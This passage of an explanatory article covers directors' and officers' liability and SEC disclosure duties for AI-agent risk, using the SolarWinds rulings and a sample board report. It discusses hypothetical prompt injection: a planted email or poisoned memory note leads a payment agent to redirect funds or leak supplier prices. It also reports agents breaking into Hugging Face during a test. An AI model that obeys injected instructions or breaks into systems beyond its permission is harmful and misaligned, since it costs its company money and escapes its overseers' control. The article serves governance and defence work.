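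Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the suit, although he described cybersecurity as "mission critical" for companies like SolarWinds and wrote that the committees' conduct looked "far from ideal" in hindsight.

| Shareholders' allegation | Judge's answer |
| --- | --- |
| The committees never reported to the full board on cybersecurity | Two working committees had the job, and poor reporting differs from having no system |
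| One committee ignored the 2019 briefing | The briefing was itself oversight, and it did not warn of an imminent attack |
| The company used the password "solarwinds123" until November 2019 | Nobody had told the directors |
| A security specialist complained in 2017 | He complained to managers, before the company listed |
| The SEC and the stock exchange had published guidance | Neither document set binding rules on managing cyber risk |

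Glasscock left open whether the duty of oversight covers ordinary business risk as well as breaches of the law, and whether directors can be liable under it for a crime by outsiders. Both questions remain unsettled in Delaware. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision for the reasons he had given.

Two well-known suits that did survive this stage involved safety laws. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had no board-level system for monitoring food safety before a fatal listeria outbreak. Boeing's board failed to monitor aircraft safety even after two crashes, and insurers paid $237.5 million to settle that suit.

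A rule that protects directors who never heard about a terrible password rewards ignorance only up to a point, because a board that makes no effort to get reports can be liable for that. A newer ruling also makes it safer for directors to ask for more information. On 13 August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed another suit against Boeing's directors, this time over a door plug that blew out of a 737 in flight. The shareholders filled 95 pages with routine board reports and presentations, and argued that the directors had ignored the warnings in them. The judge treated the reports as evidence that the directors were doing their job, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026). The board had also agreed to slow production for the sake of quality.

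### A claim over an injected agent

Applying these rulings to an AI agent is an inference. Suppose the manufacturer were a Delaware company and a planted email cost it £5 million. Shareholders would probably lose a suit against the directors if a working committee had received even occasional reports on the agent. An outsider would have committed the crime, and no general law requires a company to put a payment limit on an agent.

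The shareholders would have a better case if internal auditors had told the directors twice that the agent could change bank details without a clerk, which broke the board's rules, and the minutes recorded no response. Their case would be even stronger if a binding rule applied. New York, for example, requires the insurers it licenses to test their security every year, so directors who knowingly let an insurer skip those tests would be allowing it to break the law.

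Senior executives are more exposed than directors. In 2023 the Court of Chancery held, in a case about McDonald's, that officers owe a duty of oversight for their own areas. Companies can now adopt a clause that protects officers as well as directors, but the protection for officers doesn't cover suits brought on the company's behalf. A finance chief who knew that the agent could redirect payments would be more exposed than a director who didn't know.

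If the manufacturer is British, its directors must use reasonable care, skill and diligence. AI doesn't change that duty, only how directors have to carry it out, according to The Legal 500's *AI In The Boardroom* (2026). British companies can't excuse directors from negligence in advance, so the standard is formally stricter. But shareholders need a court's permission to sue on the company's behalf, and such suits are rare.

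### How the SEC's case ended

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown. It objected to risk warnings that described dangers as hypothetical. It also argued that weak security was a failure of internal accounting controls, as *SEC Enforcement* (2025), a blog post for securities lawyers, explains.

In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including the accounting argument. Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) describes the rest as a narrow set of fraud claims about certain security disclosures. These claims concerned a statement on the company's website that described sound password and access practices.

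The SEC dropped the remaining claims on 20 November 2025 and can't bring them again. Its release, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), says the decision "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case", so the outcome gives other companies little reassurance.

The website claim is the most relevant to companies that use AI agents. Suppose the manufacturer tells investors that a clerk approves every change to a supplier's bank account, and a manager later turns on automatic approval. The statement is now false, and anyone who keeps repeating it may be misleading investors. This is also an inference, but it doesn't depend on a new legal theory.

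The SEC's argument about accounting controls may fit a payment agent better than it fitted SolarWinds, because a check before a company pays a supplier is an accounting control and a password isn't. In 2018 the SEC reported on nine listed companies that had lost nearly $100 million to fraudulent emails, some sent in suppliers' names. It brought no charges, but it told companies to consider such frauds when they design their accounting controls. The SEC would have a similar reason to look at those controls in a company whose agent reads supplier emails and prepares the payments.

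In October 2024 the SEC fined four of SolarWinds' customers, all technology companies, for misleading investors about how the attack had affected them. Unisys paid the most, $4 million, for describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions. A company whose agent has already followed a fraudster's instructions should likewise avoid telling investors only that this "could" happen.

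### Telling investors about an incident

Since 2023, companies listed in the United States have had two cybersecurity duties. The first, under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, is to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, as uinat's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules 2026 Update* summarises. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, and the company must not delay that decision unreasonably. If the manufacturer discovers a theft on Monday and decides on Thursday that it is material, the report is due the following Wednesday.

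The second duty, under Item 106 of Regulation S-K, is to describe in the annual report how the company manages material cyber risks, including those from suppliers, how the board oversees them and what management does. Item 106 doesn't require good oversight. A company whose board hears about security once every two years can comply by accurately saying so, though it may be reluctant to publish that.

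Foreign companies listed in America have parallel duties under Forms 20-F and 6-K, according to a letter from SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms. A British manufacturer with shares in New York would therefore have to consider them.

The rule defines an incident as an unauthorised occurrence on systems the company owns or uses. A lawyer might argue that nothing unauthorised happened, since the agent had permission to edit the record. That argument looks weak, because the SEC said when it adopted the rule that even an accident can count. A rented assistant is also a system the company uses. On that reading, which no court has tested on an injected agent, four events might come out as follows:

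- **One fraudulent payment of £150,000.** Almost certainly no report from a large company, because the amount is too small to matter to investors.
- **Forty fraudulent payments over three weeks, all caused by one poisoned note in the agent's memory.** Possibly a report. The rule treats a series of related occurrences as one incident, so the company has to judge the £6 million total.
- **A leak of every supplier's prices to a competitor.** Possibly a report, even though no invoice shows the loss, because the company may have to pay more for its supplies for years.
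- **A vendor's announcement of a flaw such as EchoLeak, with no sign that anyone exploited it.** No report, because a weakness alone isn't an incident.

In the third case, the company would need logs to find out what the agent had sent. But it has to report a material incident with the facts it has, even if its investigation is incomplete, and add the missing ones later.

These rules may not last in their present form. In April 2026 SIFMA and four banking associations asked the SEC to repeal both or narrow them considerably, according to freewritings.law (2026). They argue that Item 106 gives cybersecurity too much weight, since no other risk has its own rule of this kind. *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (A&O Shearman, 2026) reports that the SEC also appears to be reviewing Regulation S-K line by line. Repeal would leave in place the general ban on misleading investors, which the SEC relied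 on against SolarWinds.

### Did 2026 bring suits against executives?

Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection for AI systems, forecast in *Harvard Business Review* that 2026 would bring the first lawsuits holding executives personally liable for the actions of rogue AI agents. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security professionals, repeats the forecast.

The prominent lawsuits over AI agents target companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, a non-profit called LASST sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging breaches of consumer law and a public nuisance. Neither report mentions an executive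 as a defendant. No attacker had planted instructions for the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Shareholders sued Alphabet's directors in November for allegedly ignoring "red flags" about AI. The suit concerns the creative works and voiceprints that Google uses to train its models and does not involve AI agents (Eslinger, 2026, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*).

The forecast was therefore unconfirmed by late November 2026, though a less publicised suit may fit it better. If "holding liable" means winning a judgment, 2026 was probably too early, since even the SolarWinds shareholders' unsuccessful suit took 18 months.

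The law on liability for AI agents' actions remains unsettled, as Anthropic itself has warned (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (The Indian Express) reports that negligence claims usually depend on whether the company failed to guard against foreseeable harm, and that shareholders might sue if a breach reduced a company's value. A manufacturer would struggle to call a payment triggered by prompt injection unforeseeable when the NCSC has warned about the weakness and OWASP ranks it first.

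Blaming the agent probably won't help either. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, America's consumer-protection regulator, refuses to treat agents as independent actors, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026).

### A one-page report for the board

Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and reports, as National Law Review's *The Board Director's Playbook* explains. A regular report on agents therefore helps the directors manage the risk and defend themselves later. The manufacturer's audit committee might receive a page like the one below each quarter. All its figures are invented.

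| Item | This quarter | Limit or target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory | 9 agents, 8 with a named owner | Every agent has an owner |
| Agents that combine untrusted content, sensitive access and outward action | 3: procurement agent, office assistant, coding agent | The board approves each one |
| Exceptions to risk appetite | The coding agent can publish software without a person's approval | None without the board's agreement |
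| Adaptive attack tests | Procurement agent: attackers succeeded in 4 of 50 scenarios within 15 attempts, and the payment system blocked all 4. Office assistant: not yet tested | A test after every model change |
| Time to revoke all access, in a rehearsal | Procurement agent: 11 minutes. Coding agent: 3 hours 40 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Incidents and near misses | 5 fraudulent emails found. The agent passed one false bank change to a clerk, whose phone call exposed it | No unreported incidents |
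| Decisions requested | Let the coding agent keep its release rights for 60 more days? Let the office assistant go on reading outside email before its first test? | |

The inventory comes first because the rest of the page covers only agents that someone has found. The ownerless ninth agent might be a connector an employee set up for a single project and forgot.

Attacks succeeded in four of the 50 test scenarios, or 8%, but with so few scenarios the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 19%. If six succeed next quarter, the directors should ask whether the supplier changed the model and whether the payment system still blocked every attempt, rather than conclude that the agent has got worse. The estimated yearly chance of a compromise can go in a note, as a range.

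Directors can use the revocation time to judge how much damage an agent could do before anyone stops it. If the procurement agent prepares 12 payments an hour, it could prepare about two fraudulent ones in 11 minutes. If stopping it took as long as stopping the coding agent, it could prepare 44. The rehearsal should measure the time from when someone raises the alarm until every login fails, because Cline's staff believed they had revoked a token that still worked.

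Industry statistics belong on the page only if it also gives the survey's sample and sponsor. ISACA's article states that 88% of enterprises had confirmed or suspected security incidents involving agents in the past year, and that 14.4% obtain full security approval before deploying them. It doesn't say who ran these surveys or who was asked, so a director can't tell whether the manufacturer resembles the companies in them. APRA found that boards already rely too heavily on vendors' presentations, and unexplained percentages would make that worse.

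### What the board decides and what managers decide

| Board | Management |
| --- | --- |
| Sets the limits on loss and lists the actions no agent may take alone | Chooses models, tools and controls within those limits |
| Accepts or refuses risks above the limits, with an end date | Accepts smaller risks, each with a named owner |
| Decides which events it must hear about between meetings | Reports those events at once and investigates the others |
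| Decides whether an agent restarts after it breaches a limit | Stops any agent immediately, without asking |

The board shouldn't choose the injection detector or approve individual tool calls. Directors rarely have the expertise, and a board that approves technical details will find it harder to challenge managers when those details fail. But managers shouldn't be able to raise the £10,000 limit on payments to a changed account on their own, because that would increase the loss the board has agreed to accept.

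The Legal 500 recommends that boards combine regular reviews with escalation of incidents, and keep a veto over continued use of an AI system. The manufacturer's board could require a call within a day if money reaches an unverified account or a supplier's prices leak outside the company. It could leave the five fraudulent emails for the quarterly page.

The head of engineering wants 60 days before removing the coding agent's release rights, because removing them now would delay a product launch. The directors could refuse, or they could agree on condition that a person approves every release in the meantime, which would remove most of the risk and take a few hours a week. If they agree without that condition, they accept the chance of an incident like Cline's for two months, and the minutes should give their reasons.

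SolarWinds' committee listed a follow-up discussion as a future event but never held it. The manufacturer can avoid this by fixing the dates for the whole year and sending the page to the full board every time, even when the committee has no concerns. SolarWinds also handed over the minutes of one committee discussion of cyber risk only after the shareholders had filed their complaint. The judge said the minutes wouldn't have changed the result, but in a closer case, they might.
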